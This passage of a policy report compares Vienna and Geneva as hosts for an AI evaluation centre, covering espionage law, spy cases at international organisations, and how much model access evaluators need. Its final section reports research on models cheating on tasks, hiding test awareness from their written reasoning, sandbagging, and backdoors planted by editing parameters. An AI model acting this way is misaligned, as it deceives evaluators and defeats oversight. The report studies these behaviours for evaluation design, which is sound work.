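Each offence carries up to three years in prison or a monetary penalty. In serious cases under the first three articles, the minimum sentence is one year in prison and the maximum is much longer. Articles 272, 274 and 301 also punish anyone who recruits for such a service, while Austria would criminalise recruitment only under its new bill. The government must authorise the prosecution of political offences and can refuse in the national interest, so a spy case can fail for diplomatic reasons before reaching court.

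None of the four articles mentions international organisations. Suppose the systems administrator from the Vienna example works for a UN body in Geneva and sells its confidential files about a third country to a foreign officer. A prosecutor would probably try article 272 and argue that the theft harms Switzerland as a host, or that the UN body counts as one of its organisations. The wording leaves both arguments open to doubt. Prosecution would be easier if the files contained information about people who live in Geneva, such as the home addresses and debts of the UN body's engineers, because the article protects residents whatever their nationality.

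Military spying on a third state in Geneva is clearly punishable under article 301. For political spying, a prosecutor has to show harm to Switzerland or to people and organisations there. Austria's present law has almost the same structure, though with a lower maximum sentence for military spying. Swiss law's protection of residents gives Geneva a modest advantage. If Austria passes its bill, Vienna will have the clearer law, because section 319a would expressly protect international organisations.

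Article 273 might cover stolen model weights, since developers keep them secret for commercial reasons. The article applies even if Switzerland suffered no harm, but Swiss courts require the secret to have a sufficient connection with the country. A model that an American company developed in California and lent to a test centre in Geneva for three weeks might lack that connection. A contract with a Swiss subsidiary could strengthen it. Section 124 of Austria's criminal code also punishes people who spy out trade secrets for use abroad, so article 273 gives Geneva little advantage.

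Outsiders have few ways to judge how often Switzerland enforces these laws. Attorney General Stefan Blättler defended his office's silence in an interview with the NZZ, saying that offences against state security involve special interests. "If we don't say anything, that doesn't mean we don't do anything," he said, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Attorney General to beef up counterintelligence*. His office may well be acting, but secret prosecutions do little to deter other spies and give foreign governments no evidence that the law works.

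### Quiet expulsions and entry bans

Switzerland usually avoids declaring a diplomat persona non grata. GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, described the usual steps in its annual report for 2024. The FIS reports a suspected officer to the foreign ministry or to the government's security committee, which consists of the defence, justice and foreign ministers. If the committee wants the officer to leave, the FIS first tells the other country's intelligence service. If the officer stays, the foreign ministry usually summons the ambassador. Switzerland formally declares the officer persona non grata only if that also fails.

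This "silent expulsion" lets the other government withdraw its officer without losing face, which may make retaliation less likely. But there is no public announcement to inform possible targets in Geneva, or other states that might want to share the name or draw conclusions from the case. GPDel reports that Switzerland expelled people in individual cases in recent years, most recently in 2024, but gives no total to compare with Austria's 18 Russians.

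In spring 2022 the Swiss government decided not to join other European states in expelling Russian diplomats after the invasion of Ukraine. It said it did not want "political" expulsions for public effect and would examine each case individually. The foreign ministry also fears retaliation, which can hurt Switzerland badly because its embassies are small. If Moscow refuses accreditation to two Swiss diplomats, the others may struggle to do their work.

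Both chambers of parliament have passed a motion, the second in May 2024, asking the government to expel suspected spies consistently. The government had supported the motion but said it would build on existing practice and keep deciding case by case, so the motion probably changed less than its wording suggests. GPDel accepts that the government has to weigh the consequences of each expulsion but insists that Switzerland must not become a "hotspot" for spies.

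The Federal Intelligence Service's *Switzerland's Security 2022* called Geneva an espionage hotspot and warned that Russia might move officers to countries that had expelled no one. Switzerland responded by imposing about 240 entry bans for espionage in 2022, compared with about 45 a year in earlier years. According to the foreign ministry, none of the people whom other European states expelled that year later came to Switzerland.

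The bans evidently stopped the known officers, though Moscow could have sent others. The number of accredited Russians remained stable until at least 2024, so there is no sign of a large influx or of a reduction like Austria's. Swissinfo also cites a claim in the Financial Times that Russia controls almost a third of its European "missions" from Geneva and Vienna. "Missions" could mean operations or staffed posts, so the claim is hard to test.

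Refusing a posting is much more common than expelling a diplomat. Before a diplomat takes up a post, the foreign ministry consults the FIS and the economic affairs secretariat, which handles sanctions. In 2025 the FIS recommended refusing accreditation to 30 diplomats or international officials and visas to 36 applicants, according to NDB. It also requested 63 entry bans. By the end of the year, the federal police had issued 51 of them and were still considering the other 12. Austria's 63 visa refusals since March 2025 are a different measure over a different period.

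This kind of screening would help an AI centre more than expulsions would, because an expelled officer may already have recruited the centre's administrator, and a colleague can take over as her handler.

### The dispute over the intelligence law

The Swiss government wants to revise the law that regulates the FIS. *The Security Policy Strategy of Switzerland 2026*, a Federal Council consultation draft, promises the service a legal basis for fighting espionage and terrorism more effectively. The government presented its bill on 28 January 2026, and a committee of the National Council, the lower house, added its own proposals in April.

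Some members wanted to reject the bill. Others wanted to return it to the government with instructions to abolish the surveillance of internet cables, protect legitimate political activity and separate counterespionage from the rest of the service (Nationalrat, *Bundesgesetz über den Nachrichtendienst*, 2026). In late June the FIS still described the revision as under way. The bill also strengthens some rights against the service. According to news.save.ch, a person who asks what data it holds about them could have the Federal Administrative Court review the answer.

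Today's powers are narrow in practice. To use its most intrusive methods at home, the FIS needs approval from the Federal Administrative Court and then from the defence minister, who must consult two other ministers. Each approval lasts at most three months. In 2025 the FIS obtained 209 approvals, counting renewals, of which 29 concerned espionage. The 209 approvals affected 24 people. Even if all 24 had been suspected Russian intelligence officers, they would have equalled only about a third of the number the FIS suspected in 2024.

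The low number may reflect restraint, and the FIS can watch people in public without a court's approval. But the number still suggests that a centre in Geneva could not count on the FIS to closely watch every officer who might approach its staff. More powers might help if the service also had enough people to use them. The revision would not close the gap for international organisations, because the espionage offences are in the Criminal Code.

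### Did FIS secrets reach Russia through Kaspersky?

In a 2025 film, the investigative team of the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that the FIS had worked closely for years with Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company. SRF had obtained a secret internal FIS report, according to which highly sensitive information from the service's cyber team reached Russian intelligence services through Kaspersky (film summarised in Swiss Press Award's *Russia affair*, 2026). Press reports added that friendly intelligence services had threatened to stop cooperating with the FIS.

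Contact with such a company is not suspicious in itself. Cybersecurity firms see attacks on millions of customers' machines, so an analyst who finds unfamiliar malicious software may ask a firm whether it has seen the same code elsewhere. But if the software belongs to Russian hackers, a Russian officer who learns of the question knows that the Swiss have found it. If the tip came from the Dutch or the Americans, he may also work out how they knew.

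Kaspersky has long denied helping any government to spy. The SRF report is serious evidence because it draws on the service's own findings, but an internal report can contain errors or reflect a quarrel between colleagues. It also does not show whether someone at the FIS meant to help Russia or was careless with a useful contact. The evidence against Ott is stronger because a jury has heard it.

The affair still weakens the common assumption that partners trust Bern and distrust Vienna. Swiss officers helped inspect the BVT in 2019, and the auditors noted that it used Kaspersky antivirus software. If SRF's account is right, the Swiss service had a more dangerous connection to Kaspersky.

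The FIS still exchanges information with more than a hundred foreign services, and in 2025 it received 13,308 messages from them and sent 3,887, according to NDB. These counts don't measure how sensitive the messages were, but no public evidence shows partners restricting this exchange, as the Finnish and Italian documents suggest they did with the BVT.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company near Zug, sold encryption machines to governments around the world. Customers valued it partly because it was Swiss and appeared to belong to no bloc. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970. They had the encryption weakened in many of its machines so that they could read messages the customers thought were safe. The BND gave up its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018. The Washington Post, SRF and the German broadcaster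 ZDF revealed it in February 2020.

The parliamentary oversight delegation reported in November 2020 that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service, a predecessor of the FIS, had known since 1993 that foreign services owned the company and that it exported weak devices. The Swiss service later used this knowledge to gather intelligence itself. The delegation criticised the fact that the government as a whole learned of this only in 2019.

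The affair matters most to the governments whose messages the CIA could read, and to others that see themselves as possible targets. If Switzerland offered China a neutral laboratory with secure Swiss hardware, Chinese officials would have good reason to ask who really owned the manufacturer. An assurance from the Swiss government would not settle the question, since Swiss intelligence kept quiet about Crypto AG for a quarter of a century. Chinese officials would want to inspect the hardware themselves or have someone they trusted do it.

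Western developers might even see the affair as a sign that Switzerland is a reliable partner, because the services that benefited were American and German. A centre that has to satisfy both sides cannot use that argument. The delegation published its findings within a year of the revelations, which counts in Switzerland's favour, but it could investigate only after journalists had exposed the affair.

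### The two cities compared

| Point | Vienna | Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian officers | At least 20 of 117 listed employees, according to journalists | At least a third of 218 in all of Switzerland, according to the FIS |
| Accredited Russians since 2022 | Down 23 percent | Stable until at least 2024 |
| Expulsions | 18 Russians since 2020, announced publicly | A few cases, mostly handled quietly |
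| Screening before arrival | 63 visas refused since March 2025 | 51 entry bans issued in 2025, besides advice to refuse visas and postings |
| Spying on an international body | No specific offence; the bill provides up to five years | No specific offence; article 272 may apply |
| Military spying on a third state | Up to two years; the bill raises the penalty | Up to three years |
| Known failures of the service | The 2018 raid, the 2019 audit and the Ott case | The alleged leak through Kaspersky |
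| Cooperation with partners | Several restricted the BVT; little is known about the DSN | Reported threats to stop, but extensive exchange in 2025 |
| Doubts about neutrality | Moscow calls the expulsions political | Crypto AG |

Geneva's most important advantage is that the FIS has better standing with the partners whose warnings a centre would need. Those partners have a longer documented record of withholding material from Austria than from Switzerland. Switzerland also makes more use of entry bans, which helps. Vienna has the advantage in public expulsions, and from February 2027 it may have the better criminal law.

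Neither city has an obvious way to guard against an engineer who has a genuine degree and a valid contract but takes instructions from a foreign intelligence service. Most of the tools in the table are aimed at diplomats, not at people working on the evaluations.

Geneva may also look safer than Vienna partly because Switzerland discloses less. A parliamentary inquiry, a leaked audit and a trial made the BVT's failures public. Switzerland expels intelligence officers quietly and says little about its prosecutions, so an equally serious failure there could stay hidden for longer. A developer choosing between the two cities should therefore ask the Swiss for evidence as detailed as what Austria has been forced to reveal, and should favor Geneva only modestly for now.

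## Have international organisations been spied on in their host cities, and did the host make a difference?

Spies have targeted international organisations or their meetings in Vienna, Geneva, Lausanne and The Hague, and in one well-documented case the host state stopped them. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught a Russian team outside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks whether states keep their promise to give up such weapons. There is only weak evidence that neutrality makes a host worse at protecting the organisations it hosts. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, and Austria and Switzerland do not, but in the other cases the host never heard of the attack, discovered it too late, or had no control over the place where the secret leaked.

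### The UN networks in Geneva and Vienna

In July 2019 hackers broke into a server at the UN Office in Vienna. The UN had not updated the server, which let them use a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. According to Sophos' *UN hacked via unpatched SharePoint server*, they probably got in through an anti-corruption tracker at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, and 33 of the 42 servers they hacked were in Geneva. They also compromised the Active Directory domains, which control who can log in to what. An intruder with that control can use other people's accounts and no longer needs the original flaw. The hackers then carefully cleared the logs, which made it harder to reconstruct what they had done.

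UN technicians in Geneva apparently noticed the break-in about a month later and alerted their colleagues in August, as Aamir reported in *Report reveals hackers infiltrated UN servers in Geneva and Vienna last year*. The UN did not tell the authorities, the public or the staff whose data the hackers might have taken, according to Help Net Security's *UN hacked* (2020). The break-in became public only in January 2020, when The New Humanitarian, a news outlet the UN once ran, obtained a confidential internal document. SC World's *United Nations withheld news of systems hack in European offices* dates that document to 20 September 2019, so the UN stayed silent for at least four months after writing it.

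Accounts of the loss conflict. Press reports give an estimate of 400 gigabytes. Insurance Business' *United Nations offices sustain massive cyberattack* reports that the UN confirmed the compromise of staff records, health insurance data and commercial contracts. But the UN's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, said at a press conference that the hackers had not compromised any confidential information, according to INCIBE's *UN data has been compromised*. Perhaps he meant documents that the UN had formally classified. He also said that the UN had stayed silent because it had not yet determined the nature and scope of the incident. Without knowing the scope, the UN could hardly be sure that the hackers had taken nothing confidential.

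No one has publicly identified the hackers. By all accounts the attack was well resourced, which is consistent with the work of an intelligence service but doesn't prove one was responsible.

Austria and Switzerland could do nothing about an intrusion that nobody had reported to them. If the UN had told the Swiss service in August, Swiss analysts could at least have compared the hackers' methods with other attacks and asked partner services whether they recognised them. Geneva's advantage in having the more trusted service is also limited, because the two UN offices shared part of a network. Through a neglected server in Vienna, the hackers were able to reach Geneva, where most of the 42 compromised machines were.

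### The hotels used for the Iran talks

Secret negotiations often take place in hotels, which are much harder to guard than an organisation's headquarters. In 2014 and 2015 Iran negotiated over its nuclear programme with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany, and several rounds took place in Swiss and Austrian hotels.

In June 2015 Kaspersky, the Russian cybersecurity company, announced that someone had hacked its network with an unusually advanced spying program, Duqu 2.0. The program left no files on disk and changed no system settings, which made it extremely hard to detect. Kaspersky then looked for other victims and, in *Duqu is back* (2015), linked some of the infections to the Iran talks and their venues. JTA, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a version of the program had targeted three hotels, each about two weeks before it hosted the negotiators.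 A hotel's computers may run its bookings, telephones and cameras, and a spy who controls them could learn who is meeting whom even if the diplomats' own laptops are clean.

Swiss prosecutors acted before Kaspersky's announcement, opening a case on 6 May and seizing computers six days later. They relied on evidence from Switzerland's intelligence service, which suspected a foreign service, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities investigate cyberattack at nuclear talks*. A source named the hotel as the President Wilson in Geneva, where talks had taken place a month before. Nobody has explained publicly how the Swiss service found out. Kaspersky may have told it. The broadcaster SRF later reported that the two had cooperated closely for years, but no evidence connects that cooperation to this case.

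Prosecutors confirmed that spyware had infected a "significant number" of the hotel's computers. They suspended their inquiry after about 18 months because they had found no evidence of who was behind the spyware, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss halt inquiry into political espionage case*. The Local reported that Austria's interior ministry had confirmed it was also investigating, at the Palais Coburg in Vienna, where many rounds of the talks were held. No result of that inquiry has become public, and no one has said what the spies learned.

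Press reports linked the program to Israel, which rejected the accusation. Even if the reports were right, the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *2016 Annual Report* gives some reason to doubt that Switzerland dropped the case to avoid a quarrel. Prosecutors need the government's permission to pursue political offences, and they requested it nine times in the year they suspended the inquiry. The government granted eight requests and had not decided the ninth by the end of the year. But prosecutors might not ask when they expect a refusal, and a well-made spying program can leave them with nobody to charge even if the government wants a trial.

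### The car outside the OPCW

The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* is the best account of a host protecting an international organisation. It contains the text of the 2018 press briefing at which the defence minister and General Eichelsheim, the head of the military intelligence service (MIVD), described the Dutch operation in unusual detail.

Four officers of Russia's GRU flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on 10 April on diplomatic passports. An assistant from the Russian embassy met them at the airport. The next day they hired a car, and the MIVD noticed them during its routine monitoring of foreign states' activities. Intelligence from a partner service helped the MIVD work out that they were preparing to break into a Wi-Fi network from close range, and what equipment they would use. By 12 April it knew their target was the OPCW.

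On Friday 13 April the officers left the car in a hotel car park next to the OPCW, with its boot facing the building. The boot held equipment for intercepting login details, with the antenna hidden under a jacket. The MIVD intervened at 4.45 pm, while the equipment was running, and escorted the four men out of the country the same day.

The minister said the MIVD stopped the hackers from getting into the OPCW's systems. She had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the Russians had little time and left behind equipment that Dutch specialists could examine.

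The Netherlands didn't put the men on trial. A trial may have been possible, because a diplomatic passport alone does not give its holder the immunity of an accredited diplomat, but Eichelsheim described his service's task as keeping such operations from succeeding. In October the United States charged the four men and three other GRU officers. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* notes that the charges are only accusations. It explains that Russia risked sending people because, when the hackers in Russia could not capture a useful password remotely, a team could travel to the victim and attack the local Wi-Fi.

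### What the same officers did in Switzerland

Two of the four men, Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov, had used this method in Switzerland in September 2016, according to the US charges. The World Anti-Doping Agency was holding a conference in Lausanne, after investigations had exposed Russia's state doping programme. The two men allegedly arrived on 18 September, broke into the Wi-Fi of a conference hotel the next day, and used it to get into the laptop of a senior Canadian anti-doping official. Other officers then used the official's login details to enter the anti-doping organisation's network in Canada.

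The evidence includes data from equipment the team abandoned in The Hague, which had connected to the Lausanne hotel's Wi-Fi on the dates in question. The wider campaign also reached the networks of FIFA, the football federation in Zurich. A front group later published private or medical information on about 250 athletes from nearly 30 countries, in some cases after altering the documents.

Swiss prosecutors opened a case on suspicion of political espionage in March 2017, six months after the conference, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss probe Russians over alleged World Anti-Doping Agency hack*. In October 2018 the justice department allowed the prosecutors to prosecute two suspects, after consulting the foreign ministry (The Local's *Swiss launch criminal proceedings against alleged Russian spies*). No verdict has become public.

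The team planned to return to Switzerland in 2018. Its members had train tickets for 17 April, four days after the Dutch caught them, and printed pictures of Russian diplomatic buildings in Geneva and Bern. Serebriakov's laptop showed that someone had researched the laboratory at Spiez, which was analysing military chemical agents, including the one that British authorities had linked to the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury a month earlier.

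The Swiss politician Gerhard Andrey cited the Spiez laboratory as a model for an independent AI test body. Its work is similar, in that trusted specialists examine something dangerous and give an opinion that may embarrass a powerful state. Russia evidently considered the laboratory worth targeting in person. An AI test body in Switzerland should expect the same interest even if it never holds a frontier model's weights, because a government may want to learn the result early, discredit it, or find out how the testers reached it.

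Switzerland helped stop the Spiez plan. A spokeswoman for its intelligence service told The Moscow Times (2018) that the service had worked with its Dutch and British counterparts.

### The Novichok report

Six months after the Dutch kept the GRU out of the OPCW's network, one of the organisation's secrets leaked through Austria. The OPCW had investigated the Salisbury poisoning, and its classified report contained the formula of Novichok, the Soviet-developed nerve agent used there. Austria had received OPCW documents on the case as a member state. In October 2018 Johannes Peterlik, the most senior civil servant in the Austrian foreign ministry, asked to see the report.

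The formula ended up with Jan Marsalek, the fugitive Wirecard executive, who reportedly showed papers containing it to business associates to impress them. In 2020 he boasted about the formula to Financial Times journalists and inadvertently gave it to them, according to Kurier's *Causa Nowitschok*. The leak therefore came to light because Marsalek was showing off, and the Dutch and Austrian services deserve little credit for exposing it.

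Prosecutors believed that Peterlik had shown Egisto Ott several OPCW documents and let him film them. In October 2025 they charged Peterlik with abuse of office and breach of confidentiality, which carried up to five years in prison. They argued that he had endangered Austria's trustworthy cooperation with international bodies, Malay Mail (2025) reported.

On 22 April 2026 a Vienna court acquitted him. The presiding judge stressed that this was no acquittal for lack of proof: the court was convinced that he had committed no crime. Trend's *Freispruch für Ex-Spitzenbeamten Johannes Peterlik* gives its reasons:

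- Peterlik had requested only one report, and as the ministry's most senior official he was entitled to see it.
- He had an official reason. Russia's ambassador at the time, Dmitry Lyubinsky, had told him in an aside that an OPCW report cleared Russia. Prosecutors doubted that the conversation had taken place, but several witnesses said that diplomats do talk this way.
- The court did not believe an important prosecution witness. Kurier identifies him as the official who had supplied the report, and who already had a conviction for false testimony.
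- Peterlik and Ott had exchanged no chat messages about the Skripal case.
- The court believed Ott, who said that he had many informants and had found the report in his letterbox.

A month later Ott told the jury at his own trial that three officials' phones had also arrived in his letterbox, and the jury did not believe him. The two courts considered different evidence, so both could be right. But the acquittal leaves no good explanation of how a secret report reached Ott's letterbox, if that is where he found it.

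Prosecutors announced an appeal but withdrew it. Peterlik's acquittal became final in July, according to News.at's *Freispruch für Ex-Spitzenbeamten Peterlik rechtskräftig* (2026), so articles that call it provisional are out of date. Lindorfer (2026) wrote in *Nach Suspendierung* that by August the ministry was expected to lift Peterlik's suspension and that he might be owed a large sum in back pay. Investigators have not been able to establish a chain from him to Marsalek.

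Russia probably learned little chemistry from the leak, since it presumably had the formula already. Kurier mentions a theory that obtaining the report was a test of courage or a proof of loyalty. Russia may still have learned from the report how much the OPCW knew. The OPCW also lost control of a document that other people could use to make a weapon.

The host made no difference here, because the Netherlands could guard the OPCW's building but not the copy in Vienna. An AI centre would face the same problem if it sent its member states detailed reports on how to get past a model's safeguards. The safety of each copy would depend on the receiving government's officials and security service, so even a very secure host could not protect a copy held by a careless ministry.

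### Does neutrality explain the difference?

| Case | Who discovered it | Known loss | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN networks, 2019 | UN technicians, after about a month | An estimated 400 GB, including staff data | Nothing, because the UN did not report it |
| Hotels for the Iran talks, 2014–15 | Kaspersky and Swiss intelligence | Not public | Swiss and Austrian inquiries, no culprit found |
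| Anti-doping conference in Lausanne, 2016 | Not clear from public accounts | A Canadian official's login details | Swiss criminal case, no public verdict |
| OPCW network, 2018 | Dutch intelligence, with a partner's help | None, according to the Dutch | Stopped the attack and removed four officers |
| OPCW report in Austria, 2018 | Journalists, through Marsalek | A classified report | Austria tried an official, who was innocent |

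The comparison between Lausanne and The Hague is the most useful because the US charges attribute both attacks to some of the same officers, using the same method. The officers succeeded in neutral Switzerland and failed in the Netherlands, but the targets and timing also differed. In Lausanne they had to break into a hotel's Wi-Fi and find one careless or unlucky guest, while in The Hague they had to sit outside a known target for hours. The Salisbury poisoning in March 2018 had also given Britain strong reason to follow the GRU closely, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* confirms that British services supported the Dutch operation. Nobody had comparable reason to expect Russian officers at an anti-doping conference in 2016, though the doping scandal might have been a warning.

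The Spiez case counts against the plausible idea that neutrality weakens a host by cutting it off from allies' warnings, since Switzerland worked with two NATO members against Russia and remained neutral. Austria's trouble with its partners also had more specific causes. If the four officers had driven to the IAEA in Vienna that April instead, the raid on the BVT would have been only six weeks old, and a service that knew how the GRU's equipment worked would have had good reason to hesitate before explaining it to the BVT. It would also have hesitated to tell a NATO member's service that was in the same condition.

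Neutrality probably has more influence on what a government does after it catches a spy. On the day of the American charges, the Dutch government named the four officers, showed their passports, and invited a British minister to share the stage. Switzerland's preference for quiet expulsions affects how much spies fear exposure, but it didn't cause the losses in Geneva or Lausanne, where the authorities had nobody in custody to expose.

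The number of targets in a city explains why spies go there, but has little to do with whether they succeed. The GRU travelled to The Hague because the OPCW was there, and planned to go to Spiez because of the laboratory. The Hague also has many international organisations, as Eichelsheim pointed out, yet the MIVD noticed the four GRU visitors within a day of their arrival. A city with many targets could still overstretch its security service, but in none of these cases did officers see the threat and lack the people to act on it.

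The quality of the security service seems to explain the Dutch success better than neutrality or the number of targets does. The MIVD was already watching for such people, understood what it saw, and had a partner willing to tell it about the equipment. This explanation has limits, because even an excellent service would have failed when the UN kept silent. The Swiss service, which did well over Spiez and the hotel, also had its own insider in 2012, when one of its computer specialists took home about 500 gigabytes of secret or protected data and planned to sell it. The authorities recovered the data in time, according to the Swiss Attorney General's office. A court set his sentence at five years and reduced it to 20 months because of diminished responsibility.

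### Brussels as a test

Belgium is a founding member of NATO and hosts its headquarters as well as the main EU institutions. Brussels nevertheless seems to have had no less trouble with spies than neutral Vienna, which suggests that neutrality is not what attracts them. In 2003 security staff found listening devices on the telephone lines of several national delegations in the Justus Lipsius building, where EU governments met, and no one ever stood trial. In 2013 Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the British agency GCHQ had hacked Belgacom, a Belgian telecommunications company whose customers included EU institutions. Britain was Belgium's ally and a fellow EU member at the time.

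Brussels therefore shows that an alliance doesn't keep spies away, and that some of them may come from inside it. But an alliance can still help a host expel spies, because retaliation is easier to bear when governments act as a group. In March 2022 Belgium expelled 21 Russians at once on suspicion of spying, more than the 18 Austria has expelled since 2020. As an EU member, Austria could also act with other governments to some extent.

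Russia and China are also likely to distrust an allied host, which matters more for AI than for chemical weapons. British and Dutch intelligence worked together to protect the OPCW, and a Chinese official considering a joint AI centre in The Hague or Brussels would ask what else those services might do there. The more closely a host works with Western services, the better it can probably protect the centre from Russia and China, but the less they will trust it. Neutral states have a milder version of this problem. Switzerland needed British and Dutch help over Spiez, and the Crypto AG affair gives others reason to wonder what it does for them in return.

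### How much can a few known cases show?

Outsiders learned of most of these cases by accident. Somebody leaked the UN's internal document. The people behind the hotel spyware also attacked a cybersecurity company, which found them. Marsalek's case came out because he showed off. Only the Dutch chose to publish a success. They did so six months later, because the American charges would have revealed it anyway, and their minister called the disclosure a "highly unusual step". Austria or Switzerland may have stopped similar teams and told nobody, and the Netherlands may have missed others. A count of known incidents would therefore make hosts look safer if they notice little or publish only their successes.

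The known cases also can't show whether neutrality itself made a difference, because other things varied with it. In 2018 the Netherlands differed from Austria in its alliance membership, the state of its security service and how much it was trusted. The attack in The Hague also differed from most of the others because the attackers had to come in person. Isolating the effect of neutrality would take a record of many similar attacks on neutral and allied hosts with equally good security services, including attacks that nobody detected, and no such record exists.

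The kind of attack may matter more than these differences between hosts. A hacker who breaks into a UN server from another continent never enters the host country, and the best defence is to install software updates on time. A team that has to work from outside the building risks detection through the host's police, hotels and surveillance. An AI centre could block much of the remote hacking by keeping its models off any outside network. Anyone who still wanted the models would have to send people or recruit the centre's staff, so the centre would depend more on the host's counterintelligence.

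## Which AI evaluations need the model's weights, and how well must weights be guarded?

Most published evaluations of the leading companies' models do not require the developer to hand over the weights. The evaluator sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. Harder questions, such as whether a model hides an ability or behaves well only because it has noticed a test, may require the evaluator to look inside the model or train it further. The developer can offer this as a service too, and keep the weights. Whether a centre in Vienna or Geneva needs its own copy therefore depends largely on how far its member states trust the developer's servers.

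### What each kind of access can show

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings and some ability to change the model. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to its inner workings.

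Dividing these further helps a centre that is worried about theft. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little more on chosen examples. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes while turning a prompt into an answer. Unlike the weights, they change with every prompt.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, safeguards on | What can an ordinary user get from the product? | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? |
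| Prompts, safeguards off | How well does the model do dangerous tasks when it doesn't refuse? | Is it underperforming on purpose? |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Does a little more training bring out abilities that prompting missed? | Does the model recognise the test without writing so? |
| Reading activations | Does the model recognise the test without writing so? | Would the safeguards survive retraining by a determined thief? |
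| Holding the weights | How much work would a thief need to remove the safeguards? | Do the developer's customers use this same model? |

Companies usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and also run separate filters that block some prompts and answers. An evaluator who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model knows the answer, so the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, often receives models with reduced or removed safeguards. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

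METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had similar access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) prompted the final model and a "railfree" version through an interface, and could read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR tried to measure the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, if it discarded those attempts. METR considered none of these figures robust.

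Access to the weights would not have fixed this measurement, because the problems were in the tasks and in how to score them. It also would not have settled METR's larger worry, that future models might misbehave less visibly because training had taught them to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule this out, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems, including the monitoring that caught earlier misbehaviour. A copy of the weights in Vienna would not include that monitoring.

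Deeper access to the model helps evaluators deal with test awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly (2026) built scenarios for the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The tested models could not reliably distinguish these scenarios from real use, which reduces the problem, but Souly still names test awareness as a limitation.

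One way to look for a model's awareness of being tested is to read its chain of thought. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Anthropic found that its model Mythos Preview wrote about being in a test 0.8 percent of the time, but that 6.5 percent of the time its activations showed signs of awareness it hadn't written down. An evaluator who could read only the model's text would have missed most of this awareness.

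Apollo and OpenAI also edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model to test whether awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when they removed the model's reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such reasoning. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it gains from wider access, but the figures come from work by or with the developers, who gain little from reporting that their models recognise tests.

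Fine-tuning can show how easily a model could learn to control what it writes in its reasoning, which matters to evaluators who read that reasoning. In April 2026 METR fine-tuned four models on small sets of examples, and their average score for this kind of control rose from 2.9 to 8.8 percent on tasks unlike those examples. Prompting alone would have shown only the lower score.

Deeper access to a model still leaves uncertainty. AISI ran an exercise in detecting *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Training the model on the same type of task as the test was effective at removing sandbagging but less effective at detecting it. Tools that read the model's activations helped but were fragile and easily confounded.

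### When an evaluator needs a copy

Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient for rigorous audits. Casper is also an author of the 2026 taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues, which points out that evaluators can do white-box work at the developer's premises, or through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It does not conclude that developers must give their weights away.

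Testing a model on the developer's servers works if the evaluator trusts that the servers run the right model and return unaltered results. Rival governments are the least likely to trust this. An evaluator with its own copy of the weights can choose any test, run it without the developer watching, and keep the questions secret. For a neutral centre, this independence might be a stronger reason to ask for weights than the need for any particular measurement, unless hardware such as confidential computing can verify what the servers are doing.

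But having a copy of the weights does not prove that the centre is testing the model in use. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a cryptographic signature before they test a model, because tests show how a file behaves but cannot establish what it is, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A signature would show that the centre had received the file the developer signed, but not that the developer's customers, or its own engineers, use the same one.

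The signature also protects against tampering. In a controlled experiment described in the same article, researchers changed about 0.02 percent of a model's parameters to plant a lasting backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. A spy who altered the centre's copy could make a safe model fail its test or hide a dangerous ability, without touching the developer's original. A government that wants to discredit a rival's model might find this more useful than stealing it.

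According to METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave access through an interface. CAISI's practice is less clear. Its agreements support testing in classified environments, which are normally cut off from the internet, so some models may have to be copied into them. If American companies do give their weights to an American agency, that is little evidence that they would send them to a building with Russian and Chinese staff.

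A centre that tested only models whose weights are already public would have no weights worth stealing. Such models can be evaluated without the developer's involvement, as METR did in 2025 with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### What else an evaluator holds

A centre that never received weights would still collect several kinds of secrets:

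- *Dangerous outputs.* A model without safeguards may answer a question about a pathogen in usable detail, and the evaluator has to record the answer in order to score it.
- *Unpatched weaknesses.* Evaluators look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Until the developer fixes the gap, anyone who steals the prompt can use it against the public product.
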